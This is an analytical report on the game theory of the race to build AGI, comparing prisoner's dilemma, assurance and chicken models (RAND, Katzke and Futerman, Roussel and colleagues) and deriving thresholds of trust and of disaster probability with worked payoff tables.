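*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought in 2024 that any arms-control agreement would be very unstable in a tight race, because each side would have an incentive to break it and would fear that others would do so. If a side has an incentive to race even when its rival holds back, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Fear that the rival will race can also ruin an agreement in an assurance game, but better information can reduce that fear.

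The fact that AI developers are racing doesn't show which game they are in, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in both games as defined above. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, objected to the arms race comparison in a 2023 article for Time. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) concedes that developers are plainly going fast, but denies that this is clearly in their own selfish interest.

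### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, works out when the race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is an assurance game. In its model, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets a benefit, A, and the other gets a smaller benefit, B, from adopting the technology later.

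If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country finishes first with probability x, which is below 50 per cent. If either accelerates, both face an expected harm, c, from loss of control, misuse of the technology and conflict between great powers. This harm rises with both the probability and the severity of a disaster.

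Racing here means accelerating, and holding back means building AGI at the baseline pace. The table shows one country's payoffs when A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3.

| Outcome for one country | Payoff | c = 1 | c = 3.2 | c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | (A + B)/2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.6 | 4.4 | −0.4 |
| Both race | (A + B)/2 − c | 5 | 2.8 | −2 |
| It holds back alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.4 | 1.2 | −3.6 |

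If the rival holds back, racing raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50 to 70 per cent. Finishing first is worth 8 more than finishing second, so the extra chance is worth 20 per cent of 8, or 1.6. In general, this gain is

k = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

Racing alone also brings the shared cost, c, which neither country would bear if both held back. If k is greater than c, a country does better by racing even when its rival holds back, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater than k, a country does better by holding back when its rival does too. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game, and its payoffs are ranked as in an assurance game. In the example, the boundary between the two cases is at c = 1.6.

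Abraham and colleagues summarise the condition by comparing the risk with the gap between A and B, which makes the necessary risk sound larger than it is. The gap in the example is 8, but a loss of k = 1.6 is enough to end the prisoner's dilemma. Even if a cautious country had no chance against a racing one, k would be only half the gap. It is smaller still if precautions slow a country only slightly. If the cautious country won 45 per cent of the time instead of 30, k would fall to 0.4.

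### Why mutual racing remains an equilibrium

If the rival races, a country gets 6 − c by racing too and 4.4 − c by holding back. Racing is better by 1.6 at any value of c, because the country bears this shared cost either way. Even if c were 1,000, racing would bring −994 and holding back −995.6, so each country would still race if it expected the other to.

This result depends on the assumption that one side's caution does nothing to reduce the risk while the other side races. In the model, each country suffers as much harm when one races as when both do. This holds even if the cautious country finishes first and the racing one never completes its more dangerous system. Abraham and colleagues list this fixed harm among their model's limitations, and say that countries would act differently if a second racer increased it.

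They don't calculate how much it would change, but we can do so from their payoffs. If a second racer adds d to the cost the first has already caused, a player gains k − d by racing against a rival who is also racing. Mutual racing is therefore an equilibrium only while d is smaller than k.

Suppose, as in the basic precipice model, that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. In the example, a lone racer wins 70 per cent of the time, so the expected loss is 0.7c. If both race, a racer is certain to win, and the expected loss rises to c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when c is below about 2.3 and an assurance game when c is between 2.3 and 5.3. Above 5.3, holding back is best whatever the rival does. Fudenberg and Koh's model, where caution also reduces the danger, has the same sequence of equilibria as risk rises.

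In the main model of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the first system built determines the outcome, and both sides are equally likely to lose control of it. A second racer adds no risk, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium at any probability of disaster short of certainty. In a comment below the post, its author notes that this changes if the loser's misaligned system can also cause a disaster. Each racer then adds its own risk, and when that risk is high, mutual restraint can be the only equilibrium.

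Harm that rises with each racer can also produce a third game. If the first racer lowers everyone's payoff by 1 and the second lowers it by another 2, each country in the example wants to race if its rival holds back, and to hold back if its rival races. Game theorists call this chicken. Each side then has a reason to commit early to racing, so that the other gives way. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic in their model, but they hold the harm from each racer fixed.

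### How much trust is enough

In an assurance game, whether to hold back depends on how likely the rival is to do the same. Abraham and colleagues stress that countries need ways to verify each other's commitments, but they don't calculate how confident a country must be before holding back makes sense. The following derivation from their payoffs is new to this report.

Suppose a country believes that its rival will hold back with probability t. Racing improves its expected share of the prizes by k whatever the rival does. Racing adds the cost c only if the rival would have held back, because otherwise the rival's own racing causes that cost anyway. The expected cost of racing is therefore tc, and holding back is better when tc is greater than k, or

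t > k/c.

When k is 1.6 and the cost is 3.2, a country should hold back if it is more than 50 per cent confident that its rival will too. At a cost of 8, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. At a cost of 1, it is 160 per cent, so no amount of trust would be enough and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

The formula also shows that moving from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game makes little difference at first. At a cost of 1.7 the race is already an assurance game, but a country would need to be 94 per cent sure that its rival would cooperate before cooperating itself. At costs between 1.6 and 3.2, a country that thought its rival equally likely to race or cooperate would still race.

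The order of the payoffs determines whether trust can work, but the amount needed also depends on their sizes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum end with a payoff of 5 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. They had raised the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. With the final payoffs, a side should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in three. With the original 3 for mutual restraint, it would need to be certain.

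Fear of losing also affects the amount of trust. In the RAND model somebody always builds AGI, but in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence. A side deciding whether to race against a restrained rival therefore compares its own attempt with the status quo, and it can't lose to its rival in either case. So how bad losing would be doesn't affect which game the two sides are in.

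How bad it is to lose affects how sure the two sides must be of each other. Suppose that winning is worth 1, a disaster is worth −9, and any attempt to build carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If losing is worth −1, a side is better off holding back only if it is more than 44 per cent confident that its rival will too. If losing is worth −3, it needs to be more than 62 per cent confident. The post replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that a country without superintelligence couldn't retaliate once its rival had built a well-aligned one. His worry is a good reason to demand more assurance, but it doesn't make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

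### Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. They start from two assumptions that they attribute to advocates of racing and do not defend. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states know this and act rationally to protect their own survival. For the first assumption to hold, they say, the system would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, and progress would have to be sudden, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress.

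Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these assumptions, beginning with war. A state that saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage would have reason to attack the rival's data centres and chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war small. A racing state could escape this danger if its rival didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but they think this is unlikely to work at the necessary scale. Or the rival might not attack because it expected to win, but that would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety. Spying makes matters worse for the racing state, because its lead won't last if rivals can steal its research, and they have more reason to attack if they can't.

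The next danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage makes it worse and more likely, though they don't estimate its probability. A system that could overwhelm a great power's military could also overwhelm the state that built it. The sudden progress that such an advantage requires would leave little time to find new methods of control, and racing would make finding them even harder.

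The last danger they describe is that a state could win the race and keep control of its system but still lose its political order. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as foreign armies. This would make a coup much easier, so an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was supposed to save.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer mutual restraint to building superintelligence, and that either would hold back if it believed the other would. Their illustrative payoffs, read in the order that their argument requires, are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is more than about 11 per cent. They argue that verification could therefore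 be far from perfect, and that an agreement would probably not need enforcement.

### How well the argument holds

To show that the race is an assurance game, Katzke and Futerman need to show that racing alone is worse than mutual restraint. Showing that mutual racing is worse isn't enough, because that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. Their three dangers are relevant here, since a state that races alone can lose control of its system, provoke an attack or fall to a coup.

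Katzke and Futerman's argument, however, depends largely on the assumption that states care mainly about survival. Such a state gains little by dominating a rival that is already holding back. A state that wants dominance for its own sake, or the wealth that superintelligence might bring, has more to gain from racing while its rival holds back. Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Amodei's 2024 call for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", which seems to go beyond survival.

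The argument is also aimed only at people who expect a decisive advantage. Someone who expects a large but limited advantage, such as faster economic growth or better weapons, could think an attack unlikely and still want to race. Katzke and Futerman accept that gradual progress would probably let other states keep up. They also distinguish racing to superintelligence from pursuing a general lead in technology, which they don't oppose.

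They claim that the necessary trust falls as the difference between mutual restraint and mutual racing grows. This is true in the RAND model, where that difference is c, but not in general. If we start from their payoffs and make both outcomes in which the rival races 10 points worse, mutual racing is worth −9 and holding back alone −10. The difference between mutual restraint and mutual racing grows from 9 to 19 points, but the necessary trust stays at 11 per cent. The necessary trust falls as the extra harm from a side's own racing grows, and a rival's recklessness doesn't add to that harm.

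One of their examples implies a much stricter standard than 11 per cent. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States refrains, and it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as loss of control. It therefore builds, even though it is 80 per cent confident that China won't. It would refrain only if it were more than 90 per cent confident that China won't build one.

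Katzke and Futerman use the example to explain how a state that cares about survival could knowingly endanger humanity. The example also shows how much their conclusion depends on dangers other than loss of control. If adding the risks of war and a coup gave building a 50 per cent chance of an equally bad outcome, the United States would need to be only a little over 50 per cent confident that China would cooperate.

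### Leaders and citizens

The people who choose on a state's behalf may rank the outcomes differently from everyone else. This most weakens the argument from Katzke and Futerman's third danger, concentration of power. It would be a disaster for citizens but could benefit the leader who ended up with the power, giving that leader a reason to race rather than hold back.

Suppose citizens have the payoffs in the RAND example, with c at 8. They should want their country to hold back if they are at least 20 per cent confident that its rival will do the same. Their leader agrees with them about everything except the value of finishing first. If she values it at more than 42, compared with the citizens' 10, k exceeds 8 for her, and she would race even if she were certain the rival would hold back. She would do the same if she valued finishing first at 10, as the citizens do, but expected to escape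 more than four fifths of the harm.

Private motives can also include personal survival. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that getting superintelligence soon might determine whether an individual dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. The post's author replied that the heads of AI companies may well take this into account, but that most government decision-makers don't.

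Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their firms' choices. Where governments don't, the game depends on the firms' payoffs, and a firm that counts only its own lost profits as the cost of a disaster has a much smaller c than its country. A race can then be an assurance game between two governments and a prisoner's dilemma between their firms.

The difference between leaders and citizens matters less for loss of control. An AI system that escaped human control would take power from leaders as well as everyone else, and in the worst case would kill them too. A selfish leader who believes in that danger has good reason to avoid it, so much depends on what leaders believe.

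### When the two sides disagree about the danger

The RAND model gives both countries the same view of the risk. Suppose instead that one puts the shared cost at 8 and the other at 1, with everything else as in the example. The optimistic country will race whatever its rival does. The worried country would hold back if it were even 20 per cent confident that its rival would too, but it can see that the optimist will race, so it races as well. The worried country ends up with −2 by its own estimate and the optimist with 5, whereas each would have got 6 under mutual restraint.

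Two worried countries can end up in the same position if neither knows that the other is worried. Suppose that both put the cost at 3.2, so that each will hold back only if it is at least 50 per cent confident that the other will too. If each thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other is an optimist, it can be at most 40 per cent confident that the other will hold back, and both will race. At a cost of 8 they could still hold back, because each would need only 20 per cent confidence. When the danger is moderate, then, each side has to recognise it and also know that the other does.

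Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect such disagreements. They think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and to underestimate the risk of losing control of it. Experts disagree about whether anyone would detect a misaligned system in time. AI capabilities are also harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two sides may disagree about who is ahead as well as about the danger.

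A government that ignored superintelligence would have no reason to race towards it. A government that believes in the prize but not in the risk is more dangerous, because it sees a large k and a small c. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, mentions the prize but not the risk. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* notes that Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control in a recent speech, though its author is unsure what to make of this. Rendall and colleagues judge that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States has some grounds for trusting China, at least for now.

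Verification alone can't sustain an agreement when one side is an optimist. It would reassure the worried country, but the optimist in the example would race even if it could confirm that its rival was holding back. A penalty of 1 for racing would cut the optimist's gain from racing from 1.6 to 0.6, and it would then hold back if it were more than 60 per cent confident that its rival would too. New research could have a similar effect without any penalty. If it persuaded the optimist that the cost was 3.2 instead of 1, the optimist would need to be only 50 per cent confident.

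## How an unequal lead changes what each side should do

In the RAND model, two countries that make the same choice have the same chance of winning, so neither starts ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a May 2026 preprint by Edward Roussel and colleagues, gives one side a lead and works out how bad a disaster must be before each side would rather pause than race. They conclude that a pause can serve both sides' self-interest. Their formulas also allow an outcome in which the leader does best by being careful and the laggard by racing.

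### Pausing, racing and winning

Two states each choose once whether to pause or race. A state that pauses takes every precaution (s = 1), and its system carries no risk. A state that races takes 85 per cent of the precautions (s = 0.85), and its system has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster if that state wins. The losing state's system has no effect.

A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A disaster is worth −C to both sides. When W is 1, a safe loss is worth 0, so if C is 2, a disaster is twice as far below a safe loss as a safe win is above it.

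If both sides make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

σ measures how much luck affects which side wins. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one side always wins in this formula. σ is the inverse of the decisiveness, m, in the version of the precipice model that includes luck. A lead of 0.2 gives the front-runner an 88 per cent chance of winning when σ is 0.1 and a 73 per cent chance when σ is 0.2.

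A side that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 on the rival, an amount equal to the safety the racing side gives up (1 − s). If a front-runner with a lead of 0.2 pauses while the laggard races, the lead shrinks to 0.05, but the front-runner still wins 62 per cent of the time when σ is 0.1. Pausing in this model therefore means working more slowly and carefully, without stopping.

### The four thresholds

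Each side has two thresholds, one for a rival that pauses and one for a rival that races. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a side's odds of winning by exp(B), where B = (1 − s)/σ. This factor is about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

| Side | Rival's choice | The side prefers to pause if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Front-runner | Pauses | W(1 − exp(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1 |
| Front-runner | Races | sW(exp(B) − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1 |
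| Laggard | Pauses | W(1 − exp(−B))P/(1 − s) − 1 |
| Laggard | Races | sW(exp(B) − 1)P/(1 − s) − 1 |

The top formula comes from comparing what the front-runner gains and loses by racing. Racing raises its chance of winning from P to a higher value, R, and each loss that it turns into a win is worth W. But every win now carries a probability 1 − s of disaster, which would cost it the value of the win as well as C. The front-runner therefore pauses if

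W(R − P) ≤ (1 − s)(1 + C)R.

Solving this for C gives the formula in the table. The other three follow in the same way.

The front-runner's thresholds rise with 1 − P, its chance of losing when both sides make the same choice. A side that would probably win anyway has few losses to turn into wins, so the prospect of even a moderately bad disaster is enough to make it pause. The laggard's thresholds rise with P because a higher P gives it more losses to turn into wins.

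Together, the thresholds produce four possible outcomes. Both sides pause when C is high enough (Safe Harmony, in the preprint's terms), and both race when C is low enough (Preemption). In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in an assurance game. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races.

### What a lead does to the thresholds

The figures below were calculated for this report from these formulas, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. They show which values of C produce each outcome.

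| Lead | Both race | Either is stable | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never | Above 8.86 |
| 0.05 | Below 2.22 | 2.22 to 6.45 | Never | Above 6.45 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | Never | Above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.35 | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |
| 0.3 | Never | Never | Below 3.93 | Above 3.93 |

With neither side ahead, two sides that put C at 5 could both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. With a lead of 0.2, they no longer need to trust each other to pause, because the side ahead would pause even if it expected the other to race, and the side behind would then do best by pausing too.

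If both sides put C at 2 instead, the lead does harm, because equal rivals could keep a mutual pause but a laggard 0.2 behind would break it. The minimum C for a stable mutual pause rises from 1.59 at parity to 3.56 at a lead of 0.2, because the pause must now be acceptable to a side that expects to lose.

The trust problem disappears once the lead exceeds (1 − s) + σ ln(s), or about 0.134 in this example, slightly less than the 0.15 that a racing laggard gains on a careful leader. A mutual pause is also easiest to guarantee at a lead of about 0.134, because both sides will then pause at any C above 3.10. With a larger lead, the laggard is more reluctant to pause, so the C required rises again.

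Small leads can be the most dangerous. At a C of 2, a mutual pause is stable only if the lead is below about 0.03, and the front-runner is willing to pause alone only if its lead is above about 0.17. Between those two values, both sides race and the risk of disaster is 15 per cent. At a lead of 0.1, for example, the front-runner would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard would not. At a lead of 0.2, the risk falls to 5.7 per cent because only the laggard races, and it wins 38 per cent of the time.

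In the model, pausing can be worth as much as racing even when the expected payoff of racing is positive. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, instead explains the argument for pausing by saying that this payoff turns negative. When equal rivals put C at 1.59, racing against a rival that pauses is worth 0.5, the same as pausing. Racing against a pausing rival has a negative payoff only when C exceeds 5.67. A negative payoff doesn't always stop a race, either. At a C of 3, each side expects −0.025 from a mutual race, but it would expect −0.19 if it paused alone.

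The outcome also depends on W and σ. When W is 1 and σ is 0.1, equal rivals can keep a mutual pause once C reaches 1.59, and they will both pause for certain above 8.86. Lowering W to 0.7 reduces these thresholds to 0.81 and 5.91. Doubling σ to 0.2 instead reduces them to 0.76 and 2.16, because giving up precautions improves the odds less when luck matters more.

Roussel and colleagues do not estimate C. They argue that people increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't measure how much worse governments think a disaster would be than losing the race. Even if C is rising, it may at first change only one side's choice. With a lead of 0.2, the front-runner pauses when C rises from 1 to 2, but the laggard keeps racing.

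### Why the laggard races against a careful leader

The table below gives each side's expected payoff for a lead of 0.2 and a C of 2, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 as before.

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Front-runner pauses** | Front-runner 0.88, laggard 0.12; disaster 0% | Front-runner 0.51, laggard 0.21; disaster 5.7% |
| **Front-runner races** | Front-runner 0.53, laggard −0.26; disaster 14.6% | Front-runner 0.45, laggard −0.20; disaster 15% |

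Whatever the other side does, the front-runner does better by pausing and the laggard does better by racing. Against a careful front-runner, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, which more than makes up for the risk of disaster if it wins. Rendall and colleagues warn of a similar problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor may determine the outcome for everyone.

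The laggard gains only 0.09 by racing, while the front-runner loses 0.37. Both would be better off if the front-runner could give the laggard something worth more than 0.09 in return for pausing. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study such a bargain, in which the front-runner shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a particular technology. They take the idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear energy.

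A simple payment from the leader to the laggard may not prevent a race. Stafford and Trager point out that the leader could stop paying once it was too far ahead for the laggard to catch up, and that the laggard could take a single large payment and keep racing. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the agreement. But when the rewards for being first are high, Stafford and Trager find that rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

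Under the Roussel formulas, both sides would have reason to race if the leader's help cut its lead from 0.2 to 0.1 while C stayed at 2. To avoid this, the help would have to benefit the laggard, such as through medical or industrial uses of AI, without bringing it much closer to superintelligence.

### The 15 per cent risk and the missing middle option

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent risk on surveys. They report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, and that 38 to 51.4 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on this scale. Earlier surveys gave a 31 per cent chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes. But the model depends on the difference in risk between a system a state builds in a race and one it builds with every precaution, and none of these surveys measured that.

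The choice of 15 per cent also sets how much speed racing gains, because 1 − s determines both the risk and the speed. If the risk were 5 per cent, a side that raced alone would gain only 0.05 on its rival, and equal rivals could keep a mutual pause once C reached 2.93. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk but still gained 0.15, C would have to reach 6.77. The thresholds depend on how much speed a developer gains for each extra point of risk, which nobody has measured.

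States in the model can take either all the precautions or 85 per cent of them. Roussel and colleagues expect that a third option, continuing with more attention to safety, would sometimes be best. In the payoff table above, if the laggard raced at s = 0.85 and the front-runner could choose any level between that and 1, the front-runner's best choice would be about 0.95. Its expected payoff would rise from 0.51 to 0.54, but the total risk of disaster would rise from 5.7 to 7.7 per cent. Some of the leader's caution in the model therefore comes from the lack of a middle option.

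### One choice, two states and one winner

This model fixes the lead before either side chooses. In reality, a leader that paused for long enough would lose its lead. When C is 2, the leader pauses alone only while its lead is above about 0.17, so if the laggard narrowed the gap from 0.2 to 0.15, the leader would do better to race again. Roussel and colleagues accept that a race with many moves would be more realistic, and expect that a side would pause until getting ahead of its rival was worth more than further safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader sometimes waits while its rival catches up.

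Leaders may also have got ahead by taking risks. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants who won the race had chosen unsafe development more often, on average, than those who lost, though this doesn't prove that taking risks made them win. A leader that got ahead this way may be less inclined to pause than one that the model simply places in front.

Treating each state as a single actor leaves out domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues give the example of an American governing party that favours short-term policies because of the next presidential election, which may conflict with the country's long-term interest. They also expect a mutual pause to be harder to sustain if more states join the race.

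The two states are also assumed to have the same W and C, but this assumption is easy to relax because each side's thresholds depend only on its own values. A commenter on *The Selfish Moratorium* argues that China mainly wants to spread cheap AI models and use them in industry, and that the race to superintelligence is largely an American idea. If that is right, China's W may be lower than America's. A laggard 0.2 behind with a W of 0.5 would pause alongside a careful leader once C reached 1.28, instead of 3.56. But if the laggard thought C was only 1, it would race no matter how bad the leader believed a disaster would be.

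The model also assumes that the race ends when one side succeeds, so a careful winner protects everyone from a reckless loser. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still build its own system. Suppose a racing laggard always finishes its system, with a 15 per cent risk of disaster even if it comes second. At a lead of 0.2, it would then pause alongside a careful leader once C reached 1.34, because racing would endanger it whether it won or lost. If it raced anyway, the risk would be 15 per cent instead of 5.7 per cent, and the leader's caution would protect nobody. Which of these cases applies depends largely on whether the winner could stop the loser from finishing.

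### What happens during a mutual pause

In this model, the two sides still compete when both pause, and one of them wins safely. When the lead is 0.2, the front-runner wins 88 per cent of the time, so the laggard is deciding whether to accept a slower race that it will probably lose.

This differs from the policy the preprint sets out to defend. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, where two of its authors work, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. While such a prohibition lasted, nobody would win, and both sides would keep roughly their present positions.

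Suppose this status quo is worth 0.5 to each side, the lead is 0.2, C is 2, and if one side breaks the agreement, the other resumes careful development. A laggard that broke it by racing would expect 0.21, so it would rather comply. The leader would expect 0.53 from racing and 0.88 from resuming careful development, so it would have good reason to break the agreement. The difficulty is now persuading the leader to give up a race it expects to win, rather than persuading the laggard to accept probable defeat, as in the original model.

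### Whether a wide lead is enough

In the precipice model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins, so a leader with a large enough lead takes every precaution and the risk is zero. In the Roussel model luck also matters, so a laggard can win from far behind. When C is 2 and σ is 0.1, a racing laggard has an 18 per cent chance of beating a careful leader that is 0.3 ahead, and the total risk of disaster is 2.7 per cent. If the lead is 0.5, the laggard's chance falls to 3 per cent and the total risk to 0.4 per cent, so a wide lead is nearly enough for safety. If σ is 0.2, however, the risk at a lead of 0.5 is still 2.2 per cent.

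A low enmity in the precipice model already represents a disaster far worse than losing, although Roussel and colleagues present a C above 1 as a departure from that model. In the Roussel model's terms, enmity is W/(1 + C), so when W is 1, a C of 2 is the same as an enmity of one third. The Trust and Subversion outcomes therefore come from the all-or-nothing choice of precautions and from luck.

In the precipice model, when enmity is one third, the leader takes every precaution only if its lead is at least a third. In the Roussel model, the front-runner already pauses at a lead of 0.2. The lower threshold doesn't mean that a smaller lead is enough for safety, because teams in the precipice model can abandon all their precautions, while a racing state in the Roussel model still takes 85 per cent of them.

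The Roussel model also implies that falling further behind never makes a laggard give up. The C at which it would pause alongside a careful leader rises with the lead, from 3.56 at a lead of 0.2 towards a limit of 4.18. When a laggard is far behind, racing multiplies its very small chance of winning by about 4.5 and adds very little risk because the laggard so rarely wins. Stafford and colleagues, by contrast, find that a laggard may stop gambling if its technology is too unlikely to succeed.

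The disagreement matters less than it seems. When the lead is 0.5 and C is 2, racing adds only 0.009 to the laggard's expected payoff, so the laggard would give up racing if it also had to spend 1 per cent of the value of winning on the race. The Roussel model leaves out the cost of chips, staff and electricity, which would probably be higher than that for a real state.

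## How likely disaster must be before racing stops paying

Roussel and colleagues fix the risk of disaster from racing at 15 per cent and ask how bad the disaster must be before a side would rather pause. People who argue about racing more often disagree about the probability. A threshold credence is the probability of disaster above which racing is worse than a stated alternative. It depends on the alternative, though many people talk as if a single figure could settle the question. With the same stakes, a side might have reason to stop at 10 per cent if its rival were sure to stop too, but no reason to stop even at 90 per cent if its rival were sure to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum complain that the usual case for racing leaves out the alternatives.

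### If the rival is sure to hold back

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has the simplest formula. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes, and both sides score 0. Winning is worth W, and a disaster is worth D, which is negative. A side that builds alone wins with probability 1 − q and causes a disaster with probability q, so its expected payoff is

(1 − q)W − q|D|,

where |D| is the size of the loss. This payoff falls below zero, and racing becomes worse than a mutual pause, once q exceeds

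W/(W + |D|).

Only the ratio between the two stakes matters.

| Disaster is this many times as bad as winning is good | Racing stops paying above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

The post's author considers nine a conservative ratio, because disaster here means that humans lose all control and probably go extinct. The author also finds 99 plausible. A commenter replies that winning could be as good as disaster is bad, if the winner gets to shape the whole future.

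The author also argues that many of the people in charge already believe the danger is great enough. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability at 10 per cent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is "probably non-negligible". Those statements are too vague to compare with a threshold. Even the 10 per cent figures may not fit the formula, which uses the risk if a side races, because a general estimate of the chance of disaster also covers futures in which developers slow down. Someone who thinks a race is 60 per cent likely, with a 20 per cent risk, and cooperation 40 per cent likely, with a 5 per cent risk, would report an overall figure of 14 per cent, but the formula should use their 20 per cent figure.

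The formula gives the risk of disaster above which one side would no longer want to race alone, but both sides may prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race at a much lower risk. If the winner gains exactly what the loser loses, a race between equals is worth zero on average before counting the risk of disaster, so any risk at all makes a mutual pause better for both. If losing is less bad than winning is good, both sides prefer to race when the risk is very low, which game theorists call deadlock. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −0.5 and disaster −9. Below a risk of 2.7 per cent, both sides prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause. Between 2.7 and 10 per cent they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10 per cent they are in an assurance game, where each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

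### If the rival might race

If one side holds back while its rival races, the rival still builds superintelligence, and the side that held back either loses or shares in the disaster. In the post's model, a second racer adds no risk, so the only effect of joining the race is to raise a side's chance of winning from zero to a half. At a 90 per cent risk of disaster, this improvement is worth only a tenth of what it would be worth in a perfectly safe race, but it is still an improvement. In the model, stopping is therefore never the better choice against a rival who races.

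Hunter Ash doubts that a country could retaliate if its rival cheated on an agreement, and he claimed that an agreement can't work unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". He argued that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building AGI is the same act as using it. The post replies that the threshold is 50 per cent only if disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good, and that it falls to 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad.

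This reply assumes that the rival will comply, which is what Ash doubts. We can include his doubt by adding the probability, t, that the rival holds back. If losing is as bad as winning is good, racing improves a side's prospects by W, weighted by the chance of no disaster, whatever the rival does. It adds to the danger only if the rival would otherwise have held back. The threshold is then

W/(W + t|D|).

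When disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent for a side that is certain its rival will comply, 18 per cent for one that puts the chance of compliance at one in two, and 31 per cent for one that puts it at one in four. The threshold passes 50 per cent only when a side puts the chance of compliance below about 11 per cent. Ash's figure could therefore be right for a side that is almost sure its rival will cheat, but it isn't a general condition for an agreement to be worth making.

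### An example with imperfect agreements

In the post's model, an agreement means a complete halt, and a rival left to race alone is as reckless as one with a competitor close behind. The following example, which is this report's own and uses invented numbers, relaxes both assumptions.

A side values its own success at 1, its rival's success at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. If it races, it finishes first with probability p, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability q. If both sides cooperate, they build AI more slowly, which halves the risk and gives each side an even chance of finishing first. If only one side breaks the agreement, it is certain to finish first and has time for some extra precautions, which lower the risk to q − 0.2. The rival honours the agreement with probability t.

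The expected payoffs are:

| What happens | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| The side races | (1 − q)(1 + p)/2 |
| It holds back and the rival honours the agreement | 0.75(1 − q/2) |
| It holds back and the rival races | 0.5(1.2 − q) |

If p is 0.7 and q is 40 per cent, for example, racing is worth 0.51. Holding back is worth 0.6 if the rival complies and 0.4 if it doesn't, or 0.5 if the side thinks both equally likely. The side should therefore race, but only just. Setting the value of racing equal to the average value of holding back gives the threshold:

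q = (20p − 4 − 6t)/(20p + 5t).

| Chance of winning a race, p | Rival sure to comply (t = 1) | Equally likely to comply or race (t = 0.5) | Rival sure to race (t = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 24% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 21% | 42% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 54% | 78% |

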